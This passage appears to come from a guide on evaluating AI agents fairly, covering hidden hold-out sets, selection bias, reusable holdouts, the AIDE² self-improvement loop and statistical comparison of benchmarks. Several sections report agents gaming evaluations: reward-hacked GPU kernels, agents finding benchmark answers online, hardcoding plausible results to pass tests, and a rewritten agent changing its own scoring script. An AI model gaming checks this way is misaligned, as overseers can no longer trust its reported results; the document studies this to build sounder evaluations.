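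As estimates of performance, however, the development scores were far too high:

| Domain | Development score minus hidden score (points) | Gain from choosing by development score (points) | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (8 tasks) | 20.1 | 4.9 | 34% |
| Scientific computing (3 tasks) | 22.4 | 2.9 | 48% |
| Machine learning (5 tasks) | 15.2 | 6.9 | 71% |
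| Physical engineering (5 tasks) | 13.0 | 10.4 | 71% |
| All 21 tasks | 17.6 | 6.4 | 52% |

Software was the weakest domain for this method because the example cases didn't expose many faults. One software attempt in seven passed every development check and scored zero on the hidden workloads. When the researchers asked the agents to forecast their hidden scores, all fourteen models guessed too high, by 21 points on average.

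The gap was also larger where the hidden cases differed from the examples by design, averaging 23.8 points, compared with 10.6 where both came from the same source. This fits the argument that a more demanding hold-out tests something else. In one task, the agent had to detect faulty bearings in machines it had no data on. Every submission scored perfectly on the development data, so those scores couldn't be used to tell good attempts from bad ones. Across the 21 tasks, choosing attempts by their development scores helped less when those scores overstated performance more.

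Scoring agents on tasks they have already seen can distort their ranking. Gemini 4 Argon's development scores exceeded its hidden scores by 35 points, and scoring it on the example cases would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. Rankings also differed in *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which had agents design cheap tests to reproduce the results of established benchmarks. Fable 5.1's test agreed best with the benchmarks it could see during development, while Grok 4.7's agreed best with the hidden ones. Each agent had only one try, so the exact order could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

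### Choosing by held-out score

Suppose a builder has 100 versions of an agent and picks the one with the highest held-out score. To see what this does, assume that all 100 are equally good, with a true average of 0.50, and that each measured score has an independent, roughly normal error with a standard error of 0.02. The score of version i is then

sᵢ = 0.50 + 0.02 × zᵢ

where zᵢ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The largest of 100 such draws is about 2.51 on average, so the winner's expected score is

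0.50 + 0.02 × 2.51 ≈ 0.55

The winner's score is about 0.05 too high. Each score was an unbiased estimate before the builder chose, but choosing the highest one also favours scores raised by chance.

When equally good agents are tested on the same tasks, the highest score tends to overstate how good that agent is. With a standard error of 0.02, this excess grows slowly with the number of versions tested, from about 0.03 for 10 to 0.065 for 1,000. It is also proportional to the standard error. For an agent that succeeds half the time, a standard error of 0.02 requires about 625 pass-or-fail tasks. With only 50 tasks, the standard error would be about 0.07, and the best of 100 equal agents would look about 0.18 better than it is. The excess is smaller for similar agents because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes their errors less independent.

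If a builder picks the version of an agent that scores highest on the test tasks, and the versions really differ, the winner is probably one of the better ones, but its score is biased upward. The builder can get a fair score by testing the winner once on a second set of tasks that played no part in the choice. Rerunning it on the same tasks would correct for lucky runs, but not for tasks that happen to suit it.

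Evaluators can also correct for the number of versions if the builder fixed the list before seeing any scores. Scores become much more inflated when each new version depends on earlier scores. For example, a builder who knows nothing about 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions could submit 1,000 sets of random answers, and the best set would score about 55%. The builder could do better by reversing every set that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote over all 1,000 sets. After the reversals, the sets would average about 51.3%, and the vote would combine these small advantages into a score of about 79% on the hidden questions, but it would still score 50% on new ones.

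Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, deliberately tried to overfit a test set of 200 items. Their attacker made 8,000 queries and saw only the scores that the evaluator released. It overfitted the set in all 20 trials, but failed in all 20 when the evaluator either rounded the scores or scored each query on a fresh subsample.

### The reusable holdout

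*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, a method meant to let builders consult a held-out set many times without overfitting to it. The builder never queries the held-out set directly.

1. The builder measures a version of the agent on the development tasks and submits it.
2. The evaluator's program measures the same version on the held-out tasks and compares the two averages.
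3. If they are close, the program replies only that the development score holds up, which gives the builder a single bit of information.
4. If they are far apart, the program returns the held-out average with some random noise added. The number of such replies has a limit.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group, here the test tasks, without revealing much about any one member. Because replacing one task would barely change the distribution of the program's replies, the builder can't learn enough about particular tasks to exploit them. The protection weakens as the builder asks more questions, but it lasts through a long series of them, even when each question depends on earlier replies.

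The same researchers also give a counting argument. If the evaluator has given k bits of replies, the builder could have seen at most 2ᵏ different histories. For ten yes-or-no replies, that is 1,024. An evaluator who demands evidence strong enough to hold for all 1,024 at once is safe whichever one occurred.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, turned this argument into a rule for systems that improve themselves. Their method, REUSE, tells the system only which candidate it accepted, if any, and sets its standard of evidence by the number of histories that could have led to the current round. With eight candidates per round, 2,304 histories could lead to round 10 with two earlier acceptances. In a test on a classification problem, a language model proposed changes to a program for 200 rounds. Always accepting the best-scoring candidate on 2,000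 test examples produced 75 false improvements in 30 runs, nearly 20% of all those accepted, while REUSE accepted none. The final programs were almost equally good, with true gains of 7.04 and 7.02 points, so the false improvements did little lasting damage, although anyone who relied on a particular one would have been misled.

Thresholdout's guarantees assume that the held-out tasks are independent draws from one distribution, and the method compares the average score on them with the average on the development tasks. If the held-out tasks differ from the development tasks by design, as they must for a general agent, the two averages will often be far apart for reasons other than overfitting, and the builder will quickly use up the limited replies. The method also doesn't protect against answers that leak through training data or web search.

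The size of the held-out set is a more basic problem. According to Hardt, the number of times an evaluator can use the set grows roughly with the square of its size, which allows many uses of a data set with 50,000 examples but few of an agent benchmark with 50 tasks. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do fundamentally better against a determined adversary. Bertran and colleagues calculate a guarantee for a test in which submitters learn only whether each submission beats the best so far. With 5,000 examples and 50 submissions, the score at the first improvement is within 2.4 points of the true score, and at the seventh within 4.7, with 95% confidence. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so with 50 tasks the same formula gives margins of 24 and 47 points, which are too wide for comparing agents.

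In practice, reusing held-out data often does less damage than the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues let Claude agents develop models on eight data sets, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from the same validation data, and saw no overfitting. A new agent that received only a 32-token description of the strategy, and never saw the validation data, matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. This suggests that the agents had mostly found general methods that take few words to describe. Replacing numerical scores with one-bit replies didn't hurt performance either. But when the researchers gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, validation results exceeded results on fresh data by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The validation sets were also far larger than most agent benchmarks, so the absence of overfitting may not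 carry over to those benchmarks.

The simplest alternative is to collect new tasks for each decision. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a rule in which the builder freezes each candidate before the evaluator gathers a fresh sample to test it. This avoids reusing tasks but can be expensive when each one takes an expert days to write.

### AIDE²: rewriting an agent against a private grade

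AIDE², which Weco AI presented in September 2026, relies on several layers of held-out data. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built it to improve the harness of a research agent, an agent that edits code to raise a measurable score (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). In the inner loop, the research agent works on a task such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

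During the inner loop, the research agent sees a public score for each solution it tries. It continues until it has spent a fixed amount of money, which covers both the model and the cost of running its solutions, and then submits one solution. The system scores that solution on private data that the research agent never sees. The private grade of an agent a is the average over the T tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) × [r₁(x̂₁) + r₂(x̂₂) + … + r_T(x̂_T)]

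where x̂ₜ is the solution that the agent submits for task t and rₜ is its score on the private data. This is the realised utility from earlier, with the private score as the utility function. In practice the system runs each task several times and averages the results.

A research agent can't earn a high grade by fitting its solutions to the data it sees, because the public and private scores are kept separate, or by using more resources, because its budget is fixed. The outer-loop agent reads the grades of earlier versions of the research agent and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it becomes the new starting point.

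The tasks came from machine-learning engineering, competitive programming and agent harness design. The research agent began as a stripped-down version of an existing system, AIDE, and used Gemini 3 Flash. The outer-loop agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and was AIDE_human, a product that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The outer-loop agent didn't change during the run, so the improved agents weren't yet rewriting themselves.

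In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing AIDE_human's 0.749. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, differs from the original in three main ways:

- **Search:** The original always built on its best solution so far. AIDE₈₅ divides its effort among five strategies and, every five steps, tries a different strategy on the best solution.
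- **Memory:** The original put its full history into its prompts. AIDE₈₅ uses short summaries, which made prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks and left more money for further attempts.
- **Safeguards:** AIDE₈₅ reminds the model that hidden data will decide the score. It also repairs a scoring script that had failed on every test case whenever a single case failed.

The repair to the scoring script was reasonable, but it can raise the private grade without making the agent better at research. The repair also shows that the code under test could affect how its own solutions were scored.

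The grade was hidden from the research agent, but the outer loop used it to choose among up to 100 versions, so it served as a development score for that choice. The winner's grade is therefore probably too high. By the calculation above, luck alone could account for up to about 0.05 of the 0.075 rise if repeated gradings of the same agent had a standard error of 0.02.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the original agent, the version from step 47, the final version (AIDE₈₅) and AIDE_human on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. Three had new tasks in familiar kinds of work: ALE-Bench for programming contests, MLE-Bench for machine-learning competitions and FML-Bench for research code. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve a physics-based weather model, a new domain. Both rewritten agents beat the original on all four benchmarks, and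 AIDE₈₅ matched or beat AIDE_human on each.

This is much stronger evidence than the private grade, because selection luck on the original tasks can't carry over to tasks that the loop never used. The gains weren't steady, though, since the version from step 47 beat AIDE₈₅ on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 despite its lower private grade. WeatherBench 2 was also only one task, with three runs per agent. Both rewritten agents found nearly the same improvement in all three runs, while the original and AIDE_human found a comparable one at most once, so the result is consistent but covers only a tiny part of a new domain.

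The researchers also checked whether selecting agents by score had encouraged reward hacking. They used a separate family of tasks in which agents wrote kernels, which are fast programs for graphics processors. The agents saw how much faster each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the speed-up remained. The share of cases they classified as reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% for AIDE₈₅. The share for AIDE_human was 39%.

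The private grade didn't directly reward this change, although grading on hidden data does favour solutions that hold up beyond the visible score. The test had 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, so the rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 pairs. The fall from 21 to 12 is substantial, but AIDE₈₅'s advantage over AIDE_human is only three pairs. The researchers couldn't say which rewrites were responsible.

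The experiment is expensive to repeat, which leaves several questions open. Two other complete runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites, fewer than the main run. The outside tests covered only agents from the main run, so the typical gain is unknown. The researchers acknowledge that noise is a particular danger in this design, because one lucky grade can make a worse agent the starting point for everything that follows.

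It is also unclear whether an improved agent is better at improving agents, the question that matters most for recursive self-improvement. The researchers used the version from step 47 to run the outer loop and compared it with AIDE_human, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The rewritten agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and AIDE_human after about 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to draw a conclusion from the difference.

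### RSIBench-Data: selecting and scoring on the same tasks

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar kind of automated research but separates the test tasks less strictly. Its agents try to improve a fixed language model by designing training data for it. In each round, the agent submits data, the system trains a new version of the model, and the agent receives that version's score and records of what the model did on the tasks. At the end, the agent chooses one version, and the system runs it again for the official score. This run uses the same tasks as the scores that guided the agent's choice, as the researchers acknowledge when discussing limitations.

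The second run removes some luck. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one agent chose a version that had scored 64%, but that version's official score was 52%. The model and the questions were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from chance. Official scores could also be higher than the scores used for selection, and the two differed by 3.89 points on average across 12 comparisons.

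The second run can't remove the advantage of training data that happens to suit these particular tasks. The rules forbid agents to train on the evaluation tasks, but the agents can still see where the model fails on them and design their data accordingly. Seeing these failures gives them far more information than the single bit that REUSE or Thresholdout would usually release. AIDE²'s private grade has a similar weakness, but AIDE² followed it with tests on four outside benchmarks, a step that RSIBench-Data lacks.

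Runs had a median of only 4.5 versions, which limits how much picking the best one could inflate its score by luck. With five equally good versions and 100 pass-or-fail tasks near a 50% success rate, the winner's score would be at most about 6 points too high. Some reported gains are too large for this to explain. The best agent, for example, raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 12% to 46%. These results don't show whether the model would improve as much on other programming tasks. To test that, Meng and colleagues suggest repeated trials, private sets of tasks and regular replacement of tasks.

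## Comparing two agents fairly

An agent can score higher without being better. It may have had better tools, more time or a larger budget, or it may have been lucky. In a fair comparison, both agents attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, and the evaluator then checks whether the remaining difference in scores is larger than chance would often produce.

Buyers often have to choose between agents without a direct comparison. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out two days apart in September 2026, at the same price per token. At launch, neither company had tested its new model directly against the other's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

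### Equal conditions

Before the first run, the evaluator should fix the tasks, tools, instructions, time limit and spending limit, and state the harness. The report should give the harness's version and contents as well as its name, because changing the harness can change which tasks an agent solves. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* kept the models fixed and enlarged the harness in stages by adding tools, written skills and specialist helper agents. Some agents then failed tasks they had solved with the smaller harness, and the largest loss was 34.7%.

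Putting both models in the same harness removes one source of difference, but it isn't always the fairest choice, because the harness may suit one model better. A firm choosing between two products should test each in the harness it comes with. The result then applies to the combination of model and harness, and doesn't show which model is better.

Two agents given the same limit may still use different amounts of it. Under an eight-hour limit, one may stop after ten minutes and another after two hours. An evaluator can give both agents a fixed budget to use up, as AIDE² did with money, or can let each agent decide when to stop and then report how much each one used.

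### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports comparisons of this kind for 9 models on 9 benchmarks of programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Earlier results were hard to compare because, on seven of the nine benchmarks, no one had tested more than three of these models in the same harness.

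The choice of harness affected both cost and accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, GPT-5 in a harness called SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in one called Browser-Use cost $1,577. Their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so using only one harness would have favoured one company's models. On two other benchmarks, harnesses built for the specific benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one and 11 of 12 on the other.

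Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. Kapoor and colleagues changed only this setting in 36 comparisons, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Their abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is a little too strong because the 21 include ties.

Even without ties, the count would be weak evidence that reasoning does harm. If the setting made no difference and each comparison were a coin flip, at least 21 of 36 would go against the higher setting about one time in five. Most configurations also had only one run per task. Still, the result shows that an evaluator can't assume the highest setting is best.

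The models in that study date from 2025, but newer ones can behave similarly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 ran a simulated business much better at "High" effort than at "Max". The company suspects the extra reasoning filled the model's context. At "Max" the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens, and the harness condensed its history more than twice as often, so more information may have been lost. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 likewise gives "high" as that model's best setting on the same benchmark. However, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found the model's results fell in roughly the same range at every setting. A comparison should state each agent's effort level, and an evaluator who tries several levels for one agent should do the same for the other.

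Kapoor and colleagues also searched the records of 1,634 runs on three of the benchmarks with Docent, a language-model tool, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. Some agents had taken shortcuts that raised their scores. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

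Obstacles such as a crashing browser or a missing file also lowered scores, and agents met them in roughly 40% of failed tasks. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore lost points for explaining why they were abstaining.

The most serious fault was in a harness for TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark. The harness gave the model worked examples, some of which were tasks from the benchmark. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they dropped the harness from their results. Anyone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken the effect of the leak for a better agent.

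Running the tests through commercial services caused further problems, because some providers replaced a model's weights under the same name without notice, and resellers could serve versions compressed to different degrees. The researchers also warn that running so many tasks in parallel may have added noise to their time measurements, for example through providers' rate limits. To compare two agents' speed, an evaluator should run them at about the same time and under similar load.

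### SWEeper-Bench

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded time and cost for 15 agents on the same 200 tasks. Each task uses a different open-source web application with a real bug that appears only after a series of user actions. The agent gets the code, a running copy of the application and a request such as "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership," so it has to find the bug as well as fix it. A second agent then uses the repaired application in a browser to check that the bug is gone and that nearby features still work.

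The benchmark appeared in October 2026, and these are eight of its results:

| Model | Harness | Tasks passed | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | Cursor | 59.0% | 12 | $6.41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | Codex | 57.5% | 102 | $0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 56.5% | 14 | $5.73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 56.5% | 28 | $11.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 56.5% | 43 | $25.01 |
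| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 51.5% | 42 | $0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 47.0% | 17 | $4.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 42.0% | 17 | $0.15 |

The top five pass rates are within 2.5 points of one another, but Claude Opus 5 cost 33 times as much per task as Qwen 3.8 Flash, and Qwen 3.8 Flash took more than eight times as long as Grok 4.6. Judged by pass rate alone, these agents would seem nearly interchangeable.

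The conditions weren't equal for every model. Qwen 3.8 Max came last, with 28.0%, but it was the only one that ran with reasoning switched off. Each model ran in its own company's harness if there was one, and in Codex otherwise. To see how much the harness mattered, Yao and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna in five of them. It passed between 35.0% and 42.5% of the tasks, and did best in Codex, which OpenAI also makes.

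Giving two agents the same instructions can still favour one of them. The standard prompt asks agents to test the application in the browser like a real user. With this request, GLM 5.3 passed 43.5% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Luna passed 42.0%. Without it, both agents almost never opened the browser, and GLM 5.3 fell to 31.5% while GPT-5.6 Luna fell only to 39.5%. Part of this reversal may be due to chance, but the results show why evaluators should use the instructions that real users are likely to give.

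Yao and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better with more time. They gave three models 20, 40, 60 or 80 minutes on the same 40 tasks and told them to keep working until the deadline. Pass rates rose between 20 and 40 minutes but not after that. The differences weren't statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from longer runs.

### Plotting utility against cost

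An evaluator can compare agents on both cost and utility by plotting each agent's average cost per task on the horizontal axis and its average utility on the vertical axis. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A buyer who cares only about these two measures can ignore any agent that is not on the frontier.

On SWEeper-Bench, with the pass rate as utility, only four of the 15 agents are on the frontier: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. If the horizontal axis shows time instead, Grok 4.6 is the only agent on the frontier, because it was the fastest and had the highest pass rate.

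Kapoor and colleagues join the points on their frontier with straight lines. A firm can reach any point on a line by randomly splitting its tasks between the two agents at its ends. They also include the point at zero cost and zero accuracy, since a firm can always use no agent. On average, fewer than a third of the models they tested were on the frontier, and the most expensive run was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks.

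The frontier doesn't tell a buyer which of its agents to choose. That depends on what a success is worth. If a success is worth v dollars, the agent succeeds with probability p and an attempt costs c dollars, the net value per task is

v × p − c

Grok 4.6's pass rate was 1.5 percentage points higher than Qwen 3.8 Flash's, but it cost $5.65 more per task. It is therefore the better choice only if fixing a bug is worth more than about $377 ($5.65 / 0.015). If a fix is worth $100, the net value per task is $56.74 for Qwen 3.8 Flash, $52.59 for Grok 4.6 and $31.49 for Claude Opus 5.

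This calculation leaves out time. Qwen 3.8 Flash took about an hour and a half longer per task, so at $100 per fix, Grok 4.6 becomes the better choice if an hour's delay costs more than about $2.80. It almost certainly does when a developer is waiting for the result, but it may not when a batch of repairs runs overnight.

Such a plot can go out of date within months because prices change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Kapoor and colleagues therefore also plotted accuracy against tokens used. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks, but on the dollar-cost frontier for only one. Reported costs also depend on accounting choices. Andon Labs, for example, excludes the discounts that providers give for repeated input.

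Sometimes one agent is both more successful and faster than another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless it costs more, the newer agent is the better choice on these tasks, regardless of how much a success or an hour is worth.

### Standard errors and paired comparison

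The net values above treat the 1.5-point gap between Grok 4.6 and Qwen 3.8 Flash as exact, but other tasks or another set of runs would have given a different gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If an agent attempts n independent pass-or-fail tasks and succeeds on a share p of them, the standard error of its success rate is

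SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With enough tasks, the range within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate will contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests. This range, called the 95% confidence interval, is wide when there are few tasks. For example, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* gives GPT-6 Astra a success rate of 28.0% on 30 Android programming tasks, with an interval from 13.3% to 42.0%.

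When two agents attempt separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

Suppose agent A solves 62 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 57 of another 100. Their standard errors are about 4.9 and 5.0 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 6.9 points. The 5-point gap is 0.7 standard errors, and two equally good agents would differ by at least that much nearly half the time.

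If both agents attempted the same 100 tasks, the evaluator can do better by comparing them task by task. Suppose both solve 54 tasks, neither solves 35, A alone solves 8 and B alone solves 3. The totals are still 62 and 57. The difference on each task is now +1 for the 8 tasks, −1 for the 3 and 0 for the other 89. These differences average 0.05, and their standard error is

√((0.11 − 0.05²) / 100) ≈ 0.033

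so the same gap of 5 points is now 1.5 standard errors.

Pairing helps because many tasks are easy for both agents or hard for both. When a sample contains many easy tasks, both scores rise and the difference between them hardly changes. The gain depends on how closely the agents' results match. If A had solved 25 tasks that B failed, and B had solved 20 that A failed, the totals could still have been 62 and 57, but the gap would have been only about 0.75 standard errors, almost the same as without pairing.

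Even at 1.5 standard errors, the evidence that A is better is weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point in B's favour to 11 points in A's. On the 11 tasks where the results differed, a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 about 23% of the time. The evaluator needs more tasks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a function that estimates how many tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size. By the standard formula, detecting a true gap of 5 points would take about 340 tasks with pairing, if the agents still disagreed on 11% of them. Without pairing, each agent would need about 1,500 tasks.

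Evaluators need each agent's result on each task to pair results, but published tables usually give only averages. On SWEeper-Bench, Grok 4.6's lead of 2.5 points over GPT-6 Astra is about half a standard error without pairing. The task-by-task results might make the lead more convincing, but the averages alone give little reason to think Grok 4.6 is better at these tasks.

Comparing many agents creates a further problem. The 15 agents on SWEeper-Bench form 105 pairs, and if all the agents were equally good, about five pairs would still show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. *evalci* corrects for this by counting every pairwise comparison, including those an evaluator might prefer to leave out, and requiring stronger evidence for each.

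### Repeated runs

Part of the noise in a score comes from which tasks are in the test, and part comes from how each run happens to go. Miller separates the two. If an agent attempts each of n tasks K times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

(V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n

where V_tasks measures how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task, and V_runs measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Repeating runs reduces only V_runs, while adding tasks reduces both.

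In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks, so V_tasks is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. Running each task twice reduces the variance by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of tasks takes as much computing as running each task twice, and it halves the variance. New tasks are therefore a better use of computing than repeated runs, but writing them may be far more expensive than rerunning existing ones.

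Counting repeated runs as new tasks makes the standard error too small. In the same example, five runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error of 3.4 points, but treating them as 500 independent tasks would give 2.2. Treating related tasks as independent causes the same problem. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Agent tasks that share a website or a code repository could have a similar effect, which SWEeper-Bench avoids by using each application only once. Such mistakes seem widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

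Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to reduce the noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the noise. Suppose the model answers some true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and others 40% of the time. At temperature zero it always gets the first group right and the second group wrong, so the score depends more heavily on which questions are in the test.

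### The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard

Some benchmarks have only one long task, so agents can be compared only on repeated runs of it. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the final bank balance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was first on the leaderboard with an average of $15,515 ± 1,074 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182 ± 2,094, also over five runs.

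The leaderboard gives ± values without defining them, and the strength of the evidence depends on what they mean. They could be the standard error of the average or the standard deviation, which measures how far individual runs typically fall from the average. With five runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √5 (about 2.24).

If the figures are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is

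√(1,074² + 2,094²) ≈ 2,353

and the gap of $4,333 is about 1.8 standard errors. If they are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is 2,353 / √5 ≈ 1,052, and the gap is about 4.1 standard errors.

Five runs give only a rough idea of how much an agent's results vary, so the usual threshold of 1.96 is too low. The t-test threshold, which allows for this, is about 2.4 here. Two equally good agents would show a gap this large about 12% of the time if the figures are standard errors, and less than 1% of the time if they are standard deviations.

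There is some indirect evidence that the leaderboard's error figures are standard errors. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which republishes results from another Andon Labs leaderboard, describes the error figures in its data as standard errors. Andon Labs may well use the same convention for both benchmarks, but this is unconfirmed. GPT-6 Astra is probably better at this simulation, but five runs don't establish it. The averages also come from the top of a list of 63 models, so luck has probably raised them somewhat.

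All ten runs took place in the same simulated business, so under either reading the ± figures show only how much the results might change if the agents repeated it. They don't cover uncertainty about how the agents would compare on other tasks, such as running a café or even a vending machine with different suppliers.

Andon Labs has acknowledged the limits of five runs. After finding a striking pattern in Claude Fable 5's conduct in five runs of a related benchmark, the company ran 24 more.

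### One success or all successes

Repeated runs can also answer questions that an average can't. If an agent has an independent chance p of success on each run of a task, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the probability that all k succeed is

pᵏ

Researchers often call the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k, and the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, pass@8 is 99.999999%, while pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

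Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on these measures. Suppose agent C has a 60% chance of success on every task, while agent D always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. With eight runs per task, C succeeds at least once on 99.9% of tasks and every time on only 1.7%. D scores 60% on both measures. As with the ThinkingBox models, raising the overall success rate to the eighth power would understate D's consistency, so an evaluator should calculate each measure for each task and then average the results.

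The chance of at least one success in several attempts matters when someone can recognise a good result. For example, a mathematician with a proof checker can run an agent eight times and keep any valid proof. A plot of utility against cost should then show the cost of all eight runs. Without a reliable way to pick the right attempt, the chance of at least one success overstates what a user would get.

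The chance that every run succeeds matters when each result takes effect immediately, as with refunds. A customer who receives the wrong amount isn't helped if the agent would have got it right on another attempt.

The chance that an agent succeeds in all eight of its runs on a task is easy to overestimate from a small sample. Suppose the agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs. Raising 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%, but this method treats the observed rate as the true one, so its estimates are too high on average. An unbiased method takes every possible set of 8 runs from the 10 and finds the share in which all 8 succeeded. Of the 45 sets, 9 leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 20%.

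### Mean, median or worst run

When results are amounts instead of passes and failures, the evaluator has to decide how to summarise the runs. Suppose two agents each run a business five times and end with these balances:

| Agent | Final balances | Mean | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | $12,000, $11,000, $10,000, $9,000, $0 | $8,400 | $10,000 | $0 |
| F | $9,000, $8,900, $8,800, $8,700, $8,600 | $8,800 | $8,800 | $8,600 |

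E has the higher median, and F has the higher mean and the better worst run. A company with hundreds of independent machines should normally compare the means, since its total profit depends on them.

The median describes a typical run. It is useful when a few extreme results come from faults in the test, such as a crashed server, and would distort the mean. It is a poor guide when extreme results are real. For example, the refund agent's median score is +1, the same as that of an agent that never makes a mistake.

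The worst run matters most to someone who couldn't survive a bad result, such as an owner with one machine and no savings. But the worst result depends heavily on the number of runs. A failure with a 5% chance per run has a 23% chance of appearing in five runs and a 92% chance in 50, so agents with different numbers of runs aren't comparable on this measure. The share of runs below a stated limit, such as bankruptcy, avoids this problem, although it is very uncertain with only five runs.

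Andon Labs' leaderboard lets readers switch to a geometric mean, which for five runs is the fifth root of the product of the balances. This penalises uneven results, and E's single zero would reduce its geometric mean to zero. The geometric mean ranks agents the same way as the average logarithm of the balance, which is close to Bernoulli's idea that extra money is worth less to someone who already has more. A reader who prefers the geometric mean is therefore choosing a different utility function.

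### Ranking agents with fewer tasks

More tasks and more runs make comparisons more reliable but also more expensive. The median cost of testing one agent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified was $163, and the highest was $1,600. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) asked whether an evaluator could run only some of the tasks and still predict an agent's score or rank on the full set. The study used results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks, covering 33 harnesses.

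In one test, Ndzomga left out all agents with a given harness, chose tasks using the remaining agents, and then predicted the results of those left out. The best methods still ranked agents well, with a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.95 when only a single agent was left out. Their predictions of actual scores worsened much more, from explaining 90% of the variation in scores to explaining 65%.

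For example, a new harness might make the chosen tasks easier for every agent. Predicted scores would then be wrong, but the order of the agents could stay the same. The experiment tests whether a subset of tasks can reproduce the ranking on the full benchmark. It doesn't show that models keep their order when they move to another harness, and the results for SeeAct and Browser-Use suggest that the order can change.

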